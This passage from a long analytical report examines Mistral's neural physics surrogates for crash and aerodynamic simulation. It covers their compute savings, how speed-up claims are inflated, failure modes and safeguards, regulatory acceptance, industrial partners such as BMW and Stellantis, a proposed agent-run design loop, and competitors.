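When a company fine-tunes Crashtral, Mistral has already done most of the computing. Whether the pre-training saves computing overall depends on how many others use the model and what they would have done without it. For an unfamiliar truck, Crashtral needed 64 fewer simulations than the best single-vehicle model. That saves about 14,000 core-hours, so it would take about 860 such projects to offset the computing Mistral used for data. The saving is much greater on fine meshes, where Crashtral needed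 one-eighteenth of the data. If a carmaker ran 50 detailed simulations instead of 900, it would save about 6 million core-hours, and two such projects would offset the computing Mistral used for data.

For large manufacturers with an archive of past simulations, $N$ may be close to zero. BMW has already run the simulations in its crash archive, so a model trained on them only has to save as much time and computing as it takes to prepare the data, train the model and check it. Preparing the data may take a lot of work, because engineers will have used different meshes, materials and solver settings over the years.

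The formula also assumes that the company would otherwise have simulated all $M$ designs, which is unlikely if it uses the surrogate to explore many more than before. Suppose a company used to simulate 50 variants, and now runs 100 simulations for training and evaluates 5,000 variants with the surrogate. Its computing bill has gone up, because it would never have simulated the other 4,950 variants. The benefit is a better design, which may be worth far more than the extra computing.

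### Fast networks and slow baselines

Speed-up figures also depend on which solver researchers choose for comparison. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve fluid equations and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Researchers claimed to have beaten the solver in 76 of the papers, but 60 of those (79%) used a weak baseline, a comparison that makes the solver look slower than it needs to be.

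McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair test. The first is to compare the network and the solver at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a solver can also run faster if it is less accurate. For example, halving the resolution in all three directions and doubling the time step reduces the computing by a factor of 16. The second is to use an efficient solver for the problem. When they repeated ten of the studies with stronger baselines, the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original in nine cases and beat the network in seven.

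Brandstetter and colleagues wrote one of the 60 papers before Emmi AI was founded. It met the accuracy condition but used an inefficient solver.

The criticism applies less directly to AB-UPT. McGreivy and Hakim mostly repeated studies of one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, for which very efficient methods exist. The DrivAerML simulations use a method that is routine in the car industry, so its engineers are less likely to have overlooked a solver that is 100 times faster at the same accuracy. The condition of equal accuracy is harder to meet, because a carmaker that can accept a rougher answer could use the averaged method, which takes less than a hundredth of the computing of an accurate run. A fair test would also compare AB-UPT with the averaged method.

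Hardware can inflate the figures too. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) reports that the network simulated a two-dimensional gas flow 26 times faster than the solver when both ran on the same CPU. With the network on a GPU and the solver still on the CPU, the speedup rose to 186 times. For a model of a chemical reaction, it rose from 72 to 734 times. The paper adds that people who run such problems at scale would typically put the solver on a GPU as well.

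Recent studies that ran the neural network and the conventional solver on the same hardware report much smaller gains than the thousandfold figures common in marketing. *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026) compares a network with a solver that calculates how a material made of several components deforms. On an H100 at the same numerical precision, the solver took 1.39 seconds and the network 0.16 seconds, so the network was 8.7 times faster, and it used 6.5 times less energy. *A Data-Free, Physics-Informed Surrogate Solver for Drift Kinetic Equation* (2026) reports a 7.7-fold speedup for a plasma problem timed only on CPUs. The speedup grew with finer grids because the solver slowed down more than the network did.

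When the solver is already this fast, training can take a long time to pay off. If the network for materials took 13.5 hours to train, as AB-UPT did on the SUVs, an engineer would have to make about 40,000 predictions to recover the training time alone:

$$\frac{13.5 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s}}{1.39\ \text{s} - 0.16\ \text{s}} \approx 40{,}000$$

*Fast and Generalizable parameter-embedded Neural Operators for Lithium-Ion Battery Simulation* (2025) also argues that a fair comparison has to include the time and computing each surrogate needs up front. Its fastest network was more than 3,500 times faster than the solver, but the figures imply that the solver took only about 6 milliseconds. The speedup therefore matters in an application that needs millions of simulations, but hardly to an engineer who needs a hundred.

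These smaller factors do not carry over directly to cars, which are far larger simulations. But solvers for car aerodynamics now run on GPUs too, including the Luminary Cloud solver that produced the SUV data for AB-UPT. Alkin and colleagues gave the network's running time on those cars but not the solver's, so AB-UPT's speedup over a modern GPU solver on the same car cannot be calculated from their report. The 40-hour running time for a DrivAerML saloon comes from a solver on CPUs, so comparing AB-UPT with it probably overstates the advantage over the fastest available method.

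A faster solver does not change the break-even point much, because it also speeds up the generation of training data. But it reduces how much a company saves on each design after that point.

### From one prediction to a design study

A hypothetical carmaker wants to evaluate 1,000 variants of a new vehicle on a detailed mesh. Each solver run takes 24 hours, and the company's cluster can handle five at a time. In this example, 100 runs are enough to fine-tune Crashtral, training takes a day, and the engineers check the 50 best designs with the solver.

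| Step | Solver only | With Crashtral |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate 100 designs for fine-tuning | – | 20 days |
| Train the model | – | 1 day |
| Evaluate 1,000 designs | 200 days | 2 days |
| Check 50 designs with the solver | – | 10 days |
| Total | 200 days | 33 days |

The study as a whole is six times faster, although each prediction is 480 times faster than a solver run. Predictions take only two of the study's 33 days, so a faster network would save at most two days. Halving the number of fine-tuning simulations would save ten days.

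If a GPU solver took two hours per crash, the study would take 17 days with the solver alone and about six with Crashtral, so the model would make the study only about three times faster.

A network can also replace just one part of a larger calculation, but the time taken by the other parts then limits the overall speedup. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) examines such a case from astrophysics, the interaction of neutrinos with matter. It compares the complete simulation with and without the network, using the production solver at the same level of detail, and finds no overall speedup.

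The same reasoning applies to the development of a whole car. If simulation takes up a share $s$ of the schedule and becomes $k$ times faster, the new duration is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left[(1-s) + \frac{s}{k}\right]$$

Brandstetter told Dotson that crash simulation takes roughly 30% of the time between a car's first design and production, and that development could fall from three years to two. Thirty percent of three years is 10.8 months, so even instant simulation would save slightly less than a year. Doubling the speed of simulation would save 5.4 months.

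His estimate of a full year therefore assumes that almost all the time now spent on crash simulation disappears. Some of it will remain, because engineers will still have to prepare a finite element mesh of each vehicle for Crashtral and will still run the solver on the most promising designs. They also have to interpret the results and agree on changes with the teams responsible for cost, weight and manufacturing. Saving several months is plausible if simulation holds up the schedule, but other work often goes on at the same time, in which case shorter simulations would bring the launch forward by less.

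## When do the predictions fail, and who checks them?

A surrogate returns a complete, plausible field for any design, even when its prediction is badly wrong. The largest errors tend to occur for vehicles, conditions or results that were rare or absent in the training data, and automated design searches often lead to such cases. Running a conventional solver is the most reliable way to catch these errors. Safety rules that accept simulation as evidence generally require the simulation to be validated against physical tests.

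### Rare results in familiar data

Surrogates can fail even on a type of vehicle they have trained on, as the October 2025 AB-UPT report shows for estate cars. The solver computed a downward force of more than 200 newtons for most of the estates. For a few, it computed a much smaller downward force or an upward force of up to 100 newtons, and Alkin and colleagues found that AB-UPT made larger errors on some of these. They had split the cars at random between training and testing, so the network had trained on only a few estates of this kind.

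Training tolerates such errors because it minimises an average. Suppose that 2% of the training cars have unusual lift. If the error on those cars triples and the error on all the others stays the same, the average rises by only 4%:

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 3 = 1.04$$

A low average error on test cars can hide the problem for the same reason. The unusual estates came from the same ten kinds of shape change as the rest, so an engineer would have had no obvious reason to distrust the predictions. Alkin and colleagues expected more estates with high lift in the training data to help.

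More data can also make training unstable, as it did when the quarter-scale cars from SHIFT-SUV were added, even when the network received the scale as an input. Training was stable on those cars alone and on the other cars alone. Alkin and colleagues suspected that the two groups pulled the network's parameters in conflicting directions.

The wind speeds suggest how different the flows are. The full-scale cars face a wind of 30 metres per second. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, give 50 metres per second for the quarter-scale cars in a public sample of the data. Dynamic pressure grows with the square of the speed, while the Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its internal friction, grows with speed times length:

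$$\frac{q_{1/4}}{q_{1}} = \left(\frac{50}{30}\right)^2 \approx 2.8, \qquad \frac{Re_{1/4}}{Re_{1}} = \frac{50}{30} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 0.42$$

The same body shape therefore comes with pressures almost three times as high and a Reynolds number less than half as large.

### Vehicles outside the training data

In *Fluid Intelligence*, Ashton and colleagues list six choices that affect a simulation's result: the geometry, the geometry clean-up, the boundary conditions, the mesh, the turbulence model and the numerical method. A new case can differ from the training data in any of them.

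Nerrise and colleagues, most of them at Siemens, measured what happens when several change at once. They applied five networks trained on the DrivAerML saloons to four other datasets, without further training. AhmedML and WindsorML contain simplified car bodies, and the SHIFT-SUV cars are quarter-scale. The table gives the error ($E_2$) in surface pressure.

| Network | DrivAerML | DrivAerNet++ | SHIFT-SUV | AhmedML | WindsorML |
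|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transolver | 4% | 102% | 73% | 104% | 79% |
| GeoTransolver | 4% | 127% | 85% | 99% | 74% |
| DoMINO | 19% | 79% | 69% | 124% | 152% |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 28% | 119% | 111% | 204% | 90% |
| GINO | 27% | 87% | 58% | 104% | 79% |

Nine of the 20 results on unfamiliar datasets had errors above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero pressure everywhere. Good results on familiar cars did not predict good results on unfamiliar ones. GeoTransolver, for example, had the lowest error on DrivAerML and the highest on DrivAerNet++. The datasets also differ in wind speed and solver settings, so shape alone does not explain these failures. AB-UPT was not part of the main comparison, but Crashtral's error of 106 millimetres on an unfamiliar pickup shows that Mistral's own models can have the same problem.

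Models that step through time can also drift into unfamiliar cases during a run, as their small errors add up. Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attractor*, warn that predictions of turbulence may then blow up, freeze or settle on the wrong averages.

### Design searches that exploit errors

Mistral wants engineers to explore thousands of variants, and eventually to have models propose designs. This makes errors more dangerous, because a search does not pick designs at random. Write the predicted drag of a design $x$ as

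$$\hat{D}(x) = D(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $D$ is the solver's value and $\varepsilon$ the surrogate's error. A program that looks for the lowest $\hat{D}$ favours designs with low drag, but also designs whose drag the surrogate underestimates. Suppose that 1,000 designs have exactly the same drag, and that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The apparent winner will then look 3.2% better than it is, on average. With ten designs, the figure is 1.5%.

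The errors usually get larger as well, because the search moves away from the training data. In *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 3,409 aerofoils (wing cross-sections) from real optimisation runs and measured how far each was from the five most similar shapes in the training data. The median distance was about 35 times that of the ordinary validation shapes, so a surrogate's accuracy on a random split is a poor guide to how it will perform in a search.

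Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) used several optimisation programs to minimise the predicted drag of a passenger car in *ShapeBench*, a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks. All the programs produced designs with very low predicted drag, but the car bodies drooped unrealistically at the rear. They concluded that the programs had probably exploited errors in the surrogate, the model that predicts drag in place of a solver. *ShapeBench* has no solver set-up for cars that could confirm this.

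An engineer would reject a drooping car at a glance, but other errors are harder to spot. On a task to maximise an aerofoil's lift-to-drag ratio, the surrogate NeuralFoil and the solver differed by about 9% for the best design and by up to 18% for others along the way. NeuralFoil's average drag error is as low as 0.37% where the air follows the surface smoothly.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

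One safeguard is to limit the search to designs for which the model's confidence is high. NeuralFoil gives each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) used NeuralFoil to design the wing of a small glider that had to land in the shortest possible distance. They required a score of at least 0.6 at all the flight conditions the glider would meet.

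Without this limit, the predicted result was 17% better, but confidence fell almost to zero and the wing's upper surface crossed its lower one. The solver failed at 92% of the operating points near the flight path, and the surrogate's median error at the rest was 13%. With the limit, the median error was 3.5%. This is strong evidence for a confidence limit, but it covers only one small wing and a surrogate with a built-in confidence score. The published AB-UPT predicts fields without such a score.

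For such models, Affinita and colleagues suggest other signals, such as how much several separately trained networks disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but networks that learned from the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Conformal prediction, another of their suggestions, uses the model's errors on $n$ cases kept out of training to set a limit for new ones. If $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of those errors, then

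$$P\left(e_{\text{new}} \le e_{(k)}\right) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 such cars and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee holds only if the new car comes from the same population as the 99. It doesn't cover a new type of vehicle or a design chosen by an optimiser, because neither is a random draw from that population.

A simpler test measures how far a new shape is from the training shapes. Lei and colleagues' data show that this distance can serve as a warning. Flagging every aerofoil further away than 95% of the training shapes would have caught 98% of the shapes from optimisation runs and only 10% of the validation shapes.

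But a shape can be close to the training data and still cause trouble. Nerrise and colleagues split the difference between a model's average error on its original data, $R_S$, and on new data, $R_T$, into two parts:

$$\left| R_T - R_S \right| \le L_G\, d + \delta_{\text{phys}}$$

$d$ is the distance between the two sets of shapes, $L_G$ limits how quickly the error can change with shape, and $\delta_{\text{phys}}$ covers differences in the solver, mesh and flow conditions. A distance test measures only $d$, so it would miss an unfamiliar crosswind if the car's shape was familiar. It might also miss the estate cars with unusual lift, because their shapes were within the normal range.

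### Building in physical laws

Physical constraints are another safeguard, but a hard constraint such as AB-UPT's optional vorticity calculation covers only a small part of the physics. Adding the governing equations to the training loss covers more. But Lei and colleagues point out that this reduces violations only on average and does not ensure that each prediction meets a solver's standards.

They trained their own networks partly to reduce the solver's residual, which measures the remaining imbalance in the equations. On the aerofoils from optimisation runs, the better network still had a median residual of about 0.0013 relative to a uniform starting flow. The solver accepts a result only when this figure is below 0.00000001, so the median was more than 100,000 times the limit.

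### Correcting and checking with a solver

Lei and colleagues therefore let a solver finish the job. The surrogate's prediction $\hat{\mathbf{U}}$ serves as the starting point, and the solver computes a correction $\Delta\mathbf{U}$ from

$$\mathbf{J}(\hat{\mathbf{U}})\,\Delta\mathbf{U} = -\mathbf{R}(\hat{\mathbf{U}})$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is the imbalance in every cell and $\mathbf{J}$ describes how it responds to a change in the flow. The solver repeats this step until the imbalance is small enough. The method, Newton's, converges quickly near the solution but often fails from a poor starting point, which is why the surrogate is useful.

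The researchers tried this on two aerofoil optimisations. The table shows the difference between the drag used in the search and the fully converged drag for the final designs, in drag counts (one count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient). It also shows the time for one generation of 32 designs.

| Method | Gap, first aerofoil | Gap, second aerofoil | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 11.8 counts | 10.0 counts | 29 s |
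| Surrogate with up to six corrections | 1.7 counts | 0.4 counts | 70 s |
| Solver alone | – | – | 1,080 s |

The corrections removed most of the error and kept a speed-up of about 15 times. They also make failures visible, because the residual stays high when the method has not converged.

This method would be hard to apply to AB-UPT's car predictions. Lei and colleagues tested it on steady flows with a fixed mesh layout, including some three-dimensional flying wings. The DrivAerML fields are time averages, so the solver has no steady equation to check them against. The method also needs a simulation mesh for every design, which AB-UPT was meant to avoid.

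Engineers can instead run new simulations of only the best designs. *CANTO* (2026) does this for simplified car bodies, which an optimiser designed using a surrogate trained on AhmedML. Each simulation uses the same procedure as the training data, with about 22 million cells and 133,333 time steps, so any difference from the surrogate's prediction reflects the surrogate's error rather than a change in solver settings.

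Simulating the shortlisted designs shows which ones perform worse than the surrogate predicted, but it can't recover good designs that the surrogate wrongly rejected. Engineers could estimate how often good designs are rejected by also simulating a small random sample of the rejects.

### Adding simulations where the model is weak

Every solver check also produces new training data. Engineers can choose further simulations where a confidence score is low or several networks' predictions differ, which is called active learning. Alkin and colleagues suggested a similar step, adding estate cars with high lift, but did not test it.

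Nerrise and colleagues fine-tuned Transolver on simulations of ten cars from DrivAerNet++, which reduced its pressure error on that dataset from 102% to 20%. But a new network trained on the same ten cars reached 22%, so the earlier training had contributed little. Across all five networks and four datasets, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure and friction errors. How closely the new shapes resembled the original training shapes did not predict where fine-tuning would help.

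Fine-tuning also raised Transolver's error on the original saloons from 4% to 35%. Mixing old simulations into the new training, and dropping updates that conflicted with the new data, kept the error to 10% without making the new predictions worse. A carmaker that repeatedly updates a model should therefore keep its old simulations and retest the model on earlier vehicles.

### The obstacles Emmi AI's researchers listed

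Training a model on almost every kind of case would leave few unfamiliar ones, but it would be expensive. In *Fluid Intelligence*, Ashton and colleagues estimate that a model for the whole range of fluid simulations would need about two million accurate runs, which would cost $104 million, and that training would cost another $295 million. A smaller general model with 200,000 runs would cost about $10.7 million, 96% of it for data. These are all order-of-magnitude estimates.

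The researchers end with five open problems. Two are the cost of generating data and the difficulty of storing it, since simulations that record changes over time can fill more than a petabyte. Training the network while the solver runs would avoid storing the data, but the network and the solver work at very different speeds. The researchers also leave open whether smaller specialised models would be better than a universal one, and whether built-in physical assumptions still help at large scale. The list omits uncertainty estimates and certification, both of which a manufacturer would need before relying on a prediction for safety.

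### What safety rules accept

Vehicle rules already allow some virtual testing. Annex VIII of the EU's type-approval regulation, 2018/858, permits it for certain requirements if the manufacturer validates the mathematical model against a physical test. UN Regulation 66, which covers the strength of buses in a rollover, accepts a computer simulation as an alternative to rolling over a complete bus. The regulation also limits how much of the energy in the calculation may come from numerical artefacts. Crashtral does not predict the energy balance needed for that check.

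Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers and is not a regulator, introduced virtual tests in 2024 for side impacts where the occupant sits on the side away from the impact. Carmakers submit simulations, and physical sled tests validate them. The rating depends on how a simulated dummy moves and the loads on it. Crashtral doesn't simulate occupants and covers only frontal impacts, so it could not supply these results.

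Aircraft rules contain a similar requirement. Under section 25.307 of the American (FAA) and European (EASA) standards for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer may rely on structural analysis only for structures on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise it has to run tests. This could favour a surrogate with a long record on variants of one wing, but the requirement would be hard to meet for a new design.

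None of these provisions mentions neural networks, so they neither approve nor rule out learned models as such. A manufacturer would have to show that the model is valid for the specific product, and a close match with a solver would not remove the need to compare the model with a physical test. Neither Emmi AI nor Mistral has announced that an authority has accepted any of their predictions as evidence.

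*Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*, a paper from NVIDIA and General Motors, still describes finite element analysis as the undisputed standard for virtual vehicle validation. Mistral likewise reserves solvers for verification.

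## What are BMW, Airbus and other customers doing with the models?

By early December 2026, no manufacturer had published a measured result from a Mistral physics model or announced that it used one routinely. Stellantis is reportedly testing Crashtral on its own crash data. BMW is working with Mistral on AI for crash simulation, but mainly describes a model that analyses the solver's results, rather than one that predicts crashes instead of the solver. The table shows what is public about the six best-known partners.

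| Company | Work with Mistral | Physics model? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | Analysis of crash simulations | Unclear | In development |
| Stellantis | Crashtral; language-model tools for staff and drivers | Yes, Crashtral | Trial |
| Airbus | Technical documents, part design, on-board AI, defence | Possibly, for part design | Five-year agreement, some work under way |
| ASML | Part design, surrogates, control loops | Yes, surrogates | Early work |
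| Safran | Not public | Not public | Named as a partner |
| Siemens Energy | Not public | Not public | Named as a partner |

### BMW's crash simulations

BMW and Mistral announced their partnership on 28 May 2026. They are building what BMW calls a Large Industry Model, an AI system trained on engineering and simulation data from one industry. BMW is contributing its archive of more than a petabyte of past crash simulations, and Mistral its experience in training models. BMW described the project as a first step towards using such models elsewhere in vehicle development.

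AI could help with crash simulation by predicting how a new design will deform, as Crashtral does, or by analyzing runs that the solver has already finished. In July, BMW Group (2026) gave examples of the analysis it wants, including finding where a structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress and which anomalies deserve a closer look. BMW called the AI a copilot for its engineers, not a replacement. Mistral describes the project as building "multimodal reasoning models on engineering data". That also sounds more like analysis than prediction, because a reasoning model usually works through a question in steps, while a surrogate maps a design straight to a field.

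Press reports differ on whether BMW is using AI to analyse crash tests or to simulate them. Auffray's *Sur l’IA industrielle, BMW repense l’analyse des crash tests* describes a foundation model specialised in analysing crash tests, while Le Monde Informatique's *BMW s'appuie sur Mistral pour simuler ses crash tests* describes simulating the impacts with AI as the first step. BMW's statements support Auffray's description, but they don't rule out a surrogate model that simulates impacts, and the same archive could train both models.

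A surrogate saves computing time, whereas an analysis model saves only the engineer's time. Suppose an engineer thickens a beam at the front of a car. A surrogate would predict the new crash within minutes. With an analysis model, the solver would still run for hours, and the AI would then identify, for instance, that the beam had bent sideways instead of crumpling. That could still be valuable at BMW, which runs thousands of virtual crashes a week. If BMW ran 2,000 and an engineer spent half an hour on each result, reading them all would take 1,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 25 people.

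BMW's archive would also be unusually good training data for a surrogate. At 2,000 simulated crashes a week, BMW would match the number of simulations in Mistral's whole crash dataset in about six months. BMW simulates many kinds of impact, while Crashtral was trained on only one.

Neither company has published an accuracy figure, and BMW's May and July statements include no measured time saving or date for introducing the system. Auffray wrote that BMW was integrating the model as well as developing it, which suggests more than a laboratory experiment but does not show that BMW uses it routinely.

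If BMW later reports faster development, it may be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Mistral. Technology Magazine (2026) reported in March, two months before the announcement, that BMW was already applying AI to simulations of crashes, aerodynamics and automated driving. It also reported that BMW avoids depending on particular suppliers of language models. Mistral calls itself "a central partner" in the Large Industry Model project, so the project may have other partners.

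Gosselin (2026), in *Techno décryptée : BMW et l'IA dans les tests d’impact*, reports that BMW has separately become the first carmaker in Germany to officially replace some physical crash tests with virtual simulations. Gosselin presents this as a parallel development, without attributing it to Mistral's AI. It is therefore evidence that authorities accept some of BMW's simulations, but not that they accept predictions from a neural network.

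### Stellantis and Crashtral

Stellantis, whose brands include Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, was using Mistral's language models long before Crashtral existed. The two companies had worked together for more than a year when they expanded their partnership in February 2025. The projects Just Auto listed were a tool for analysing the vehicle-component database, a chatbot that helps employees buy company cars, and automatic processing of feedback from test fleets and customer surveys. The companies have also developed an in-car assistant, as Mistral's *Building a more intelligent car* (2026) describes.

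Ned Curic, then Stellantis's chief engineering and technology officer, said the technology reduced the wait for an analysis from weeks to minutes, according to Reuters' *Stellantis and Mistral AI expand their AI strategic partnership* (2025). This is the most specific benefit any of the six companies has described, but it comes from using language models to analyze company data. It isn't evidence of how well Mistral's physics models predict a crash.

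Stellantis's trial of Crashtral is much more recent. Faisal reported on 3 December that the company was testing the model against its own crash data. Mistral wrote in its announcement that day that customers and partners were "starting to evaluate" the model in this way. The Indian carmaker Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration, and Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company from the same group, is evaluating the model for industrial use.

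The results of these trials will depend on whether the carmakers first train the model on their own vehicles. Without such training, Crashtral's predictions for an unfamiliar pickup were far too inaccurate to guide a design. Mistral plans to offer fine-tuning through Forge after it releases the weights in January 2027. Unless it makes exceptions for early partners, the first trials may test the model without this training, when it is least accurate.

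### Airbus, ASML and the other partners

Airbus signed its five-year agreement with Mistral on 28 May too. It is buying licences for Mistral's full range of products, which it can run on its own computers or in clouds it trusts (Airbus, 2026). It also gets access to Mistral's leading researchers and some influence over which products Mistral develops. Quartz (2026) reported that the financial terms of the Airbus and BMW deals were not published.

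Simulation is a small part of this plan. Airbus lists it under engineering and design, and gives optimising aircraft parts as an example. The other areas are writing technical documents, recognising objects from on board aircraft and spacecraft, and military uses such as investigating cyberattacks. Airbus calls them all "potential areas for collaboration, some of which have already begun", but doesn't specify which. Writing technical documents requires only a language model, so the work that has begun may not involve Physics AI.

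ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines and an investor in Mistral, is the only one of these industrial partners outside the car industry with a publicly stated surrogate project. According to Mistral, ASML has started work on high-performance part design, surrogates and control loops, which continuously measure and adjust a machine's state. A fast surrogate could help by predicting, for example, how a component will expand as it warms up, early enough for the machine to compensate. Mistral wrote that the work was meant to demonstrate that AI can create value in such machines, so ASML was still finding out in May 2026 whether it does.

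In its May post introducing Physics AI, Mistral named Safran, a French maker of aircraft engines, and Siemens Energy, a German maker of turbines and grid equipment, alongside ASML and Airbus as partners that could benefit from the technology. That sentence is the only public information connecting Safran or Siemens Energy to the models. Both companies' products depend on airflow and heat, so they would be natural customers, but there is no public evidence that either has started using a model.

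In December, Mistral wrote that ten leading companies in the car, aerospace, semiconductor and manufacturing industries, including five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies, had chosen it in 2026 as their partner for "Sovereign AI in engineering". The count is Mistral's own and covers its engineering services as a whole, including language models. A company can also choose a partner well before it uses any product, so the figure doesn't show that all ten use Physics AI.

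### What Mistral sells around the models

Mistral sells Physics AI to manufacturers as part of a package that also includes language models, tools for training and adapting models, software for building and monitoring automated workflows, a coding assistant, computing infrastructure and the services of Mistral's experts. For example, a carmaker could use a language model to find the requirements for a part in its documents and a physics model to check whether a design meets them.

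To adapt Crashtral through Forge, Mistral's fine-tuning service, a carmaker would start with the published weights, train the model on most of a set of its own crash simulations, and test it on the rest. Mistral says customers will keep control of their data and its team will work with them on the process. That help matters because the customer has to decide which simulations to include and how large an error to accept, and few crash engineers have trained a transformer.

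Carmakers that want to keep their designs confidential can then run the adapted model on their own machines. For the physics model itself, this takes little hardware. Crashtral's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, which occupy about 3 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. Mistral Large 4, the company's largest language model, has about a trillion. At the same precision, its parameters alone fill

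$$\frac{10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{141 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}} \approx 14.2$$

A company would need at least 15 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, with 141 GB of memory each, for the language model. A manufacturer keeping both models in-house needs far more hardware for the language model than for the physics model, unless it uses a smaller language model or stores the parameters less precisely.

Mistral also sends its own engineers to work with customers. Airbus expects "made-to-measure support" from them, and the Munich hub employs engineers for this work. Such projects suit manufacturers whose simulation archives and software differ, but each project needs skilled staff, so Mistral can't add customers as easily as it could with a finished program. The services also let Mistral earn money from a model whose weights anyone will be able to download.

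### A design loop run by an agent

Mistral wants these parts to work together with little human intervention. In its May post, it wrote that engineers would define the goal and verify the outcome, and "the stack executes in between". The software in between would include an agent, a language model that can call other programs, read their output and decide what to do next. For a car's front structure, the loop could work like this:

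1. An engineer sets the goal and the limits. The agent should reduce the load on the occupants in a frontal crash without adding more than two kilograms, and may change only the thickness and shape of certain beams.
2. The agent proposes a change, such as a thinner front section on two beams, and writes the commands that make the change in the design software.
3. A meshing program updates the vehicle's mesh and checks that no parts intersect.
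4. The agent calls Crashtral, which predicts the displacement, stress and strain over the course of the crash.
5. An ordinary program reduces these fields to a few numbers, such as the occupant load criterion, the peak deceleration and the added mass.
6. The agent compares the numbers with those of earlier designs and proposes another change.
7. After a set number of designs, the agent sends the best few to the solver. The engineer examines the results and decides which design to develop further.

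The program in step 5 is necessary because a language model can't read all the data for a simulated crash. A mesh of 20 million nodes, with three displacement values per node at each of 20 moments, yields 1.2 billion numbers.

The loop would be fast enough to be useful. One GPU would take ten hours to predict the results for 200 designs at three minutes each, and the solver would need up to another day if the cluster ran the best five in parallel. But if each mesh took ten minutes to prepare, the 200 meshes would take 33 hours, longer than either the predictions or the solver runs. Automating the steps around the physics model may therefore matter more than making the model faster.

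An agent also adds a source of error. Each design requires perhaps four calls to other programs, so 200 designs require 800. If the agent makes an undetected mistake in one call out of a thousand, such as changing the wrong beam or confusing millimetres with metres, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the whole search without one is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{800} \approx 0.45$$

If a mesh does not match the design change the agent intended, Crashtral would still return a plausible crash prediction, but for the wrong design. The solver would not detect the mistake either if given the same mesh, so the software also has to check each mesh against the intended change.

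Companies have demonstrated several of these steps separately. Mistral's online demonstration of Crashtral covers step 4, except that a visitor chooses the design changes instead of the agent. Emmi AI's *NeuralWing* searches automatically for better wings, but it varies a handful of numbers and does not need a language model to propose changes. Mistral's assistant, Vibe, already carries out long programming tasks with several tools. Engineers routinely send the best designs to a solver.

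Mistral has not published a test of the complete loop in which an agent found a better vehicle and a solver confirmed the improvement. In May, it described a system it was still building. Neil Ashton made a more modest claim in December, when he told Dotson that engineers could use Crashtral to narrow down their designs and run fewer long simulations, which requires no agent.

It is also unclear how much a language model would add. If the task is only to choose the thicknesses of ten beams, a conventional optimisation program can search the options with much less computing. A language model could be more useful for changes that are hard to express as a list of numbers, such as adding a reinforcing rib or moving a row of welds, or for applying written manufacturing rules. A fair test would give both methods the same number of Crashtral predictions, then run their best designs in the solver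 and compare the results.

### The collaboration with NVIDIA

On 21 October 2026, Mistral announced that it would work with NVIDIA on such closed loops, in which simulation results feed into model training and new designs. Mistral contributes Mistral Large 4 and its software for generating data and training physics models. NVIDIA contributes three existing sets of tools. CUDA-X is a collection of libraries that speed up calculations on NVIDIA GPUs. Warp lets developers write simulations in Python and run them on GPUs. Omniverse builds 3D scenes, including "SimReady" objects, which carry physical properties such as mass so that simulations can use them directly.

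The two companies also plan public benchmarks and open datasets to let researchers and manufacturers compare physics models on the same cases. The announcement gave no release dates and included no finished benchmark or dataset, and neither company had announced one by early December. The Crashtral model, which followed six weeks after the announcement, can process very large meshes on several NVIDIA GPUs, but it is not a shared benchmark.

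Open benchmarks for physics models already exist. Elrefaie released *CarCrashNet* in May because crash simulation lacked an open, validated dataset as large as those in other fields. Mistral and NVIDIA could add more vehicles, other kinds of impact or the finer meshes that carmakers use. Because both companies develop physics models that the benchmarks would rank, the rankings would be more convincing if outside researchers chose the test cases and kept them secret until the developers had submitted their models.

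There is a clearer need for tests of engineering agents. Mistral and NVIDIA want to measure whether an agent can use engineering software, complete a multi-step task and produce a technically correct result, and how much time and computing it needs. The tests would cover mechanical engineering and electronic circuit design. For the crash loop, a test could give the agent a vehicle and a target, simulate its chosen design with a solver, and award points only if the design meets the target in that simulation.

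## Who competes with Mistral in AI for engineering simulation?

Mistral competes with the companies whose solvers engineers already use, such as Synopsys, Siemens, Dassault Systèmes and Cadence. It also competes with NVIDIA and with specialists such as PhysicsX, a London company with about 300 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to apply their language models to engineering. Few companies combine language models, physics models and their own computing infrastructure, and Brandstetter says that Mistral's position has no direct equivalent. NVIDIA also has all three, but it mainly equips other software companies.

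| Company | What it already has | Recent AI product | Named users or partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Language models, physics models, data centres | Crashtral | BMW, Stellantis, Airbus |
| Synopsys | Ansys solvers, chip-design software | Multiphysics Fusion | Cisco, MediaTek, Samsung Foundry |
| Siemens | Design software, its own and Altair's solvers | NVIDIA's models inside its flow solver | NVIDIA, PhysicsX |
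| NVIDIA | Chips, language models, physics models | PhysicsNeMo and Apollo | Samsung, Siemens, Synopsys |
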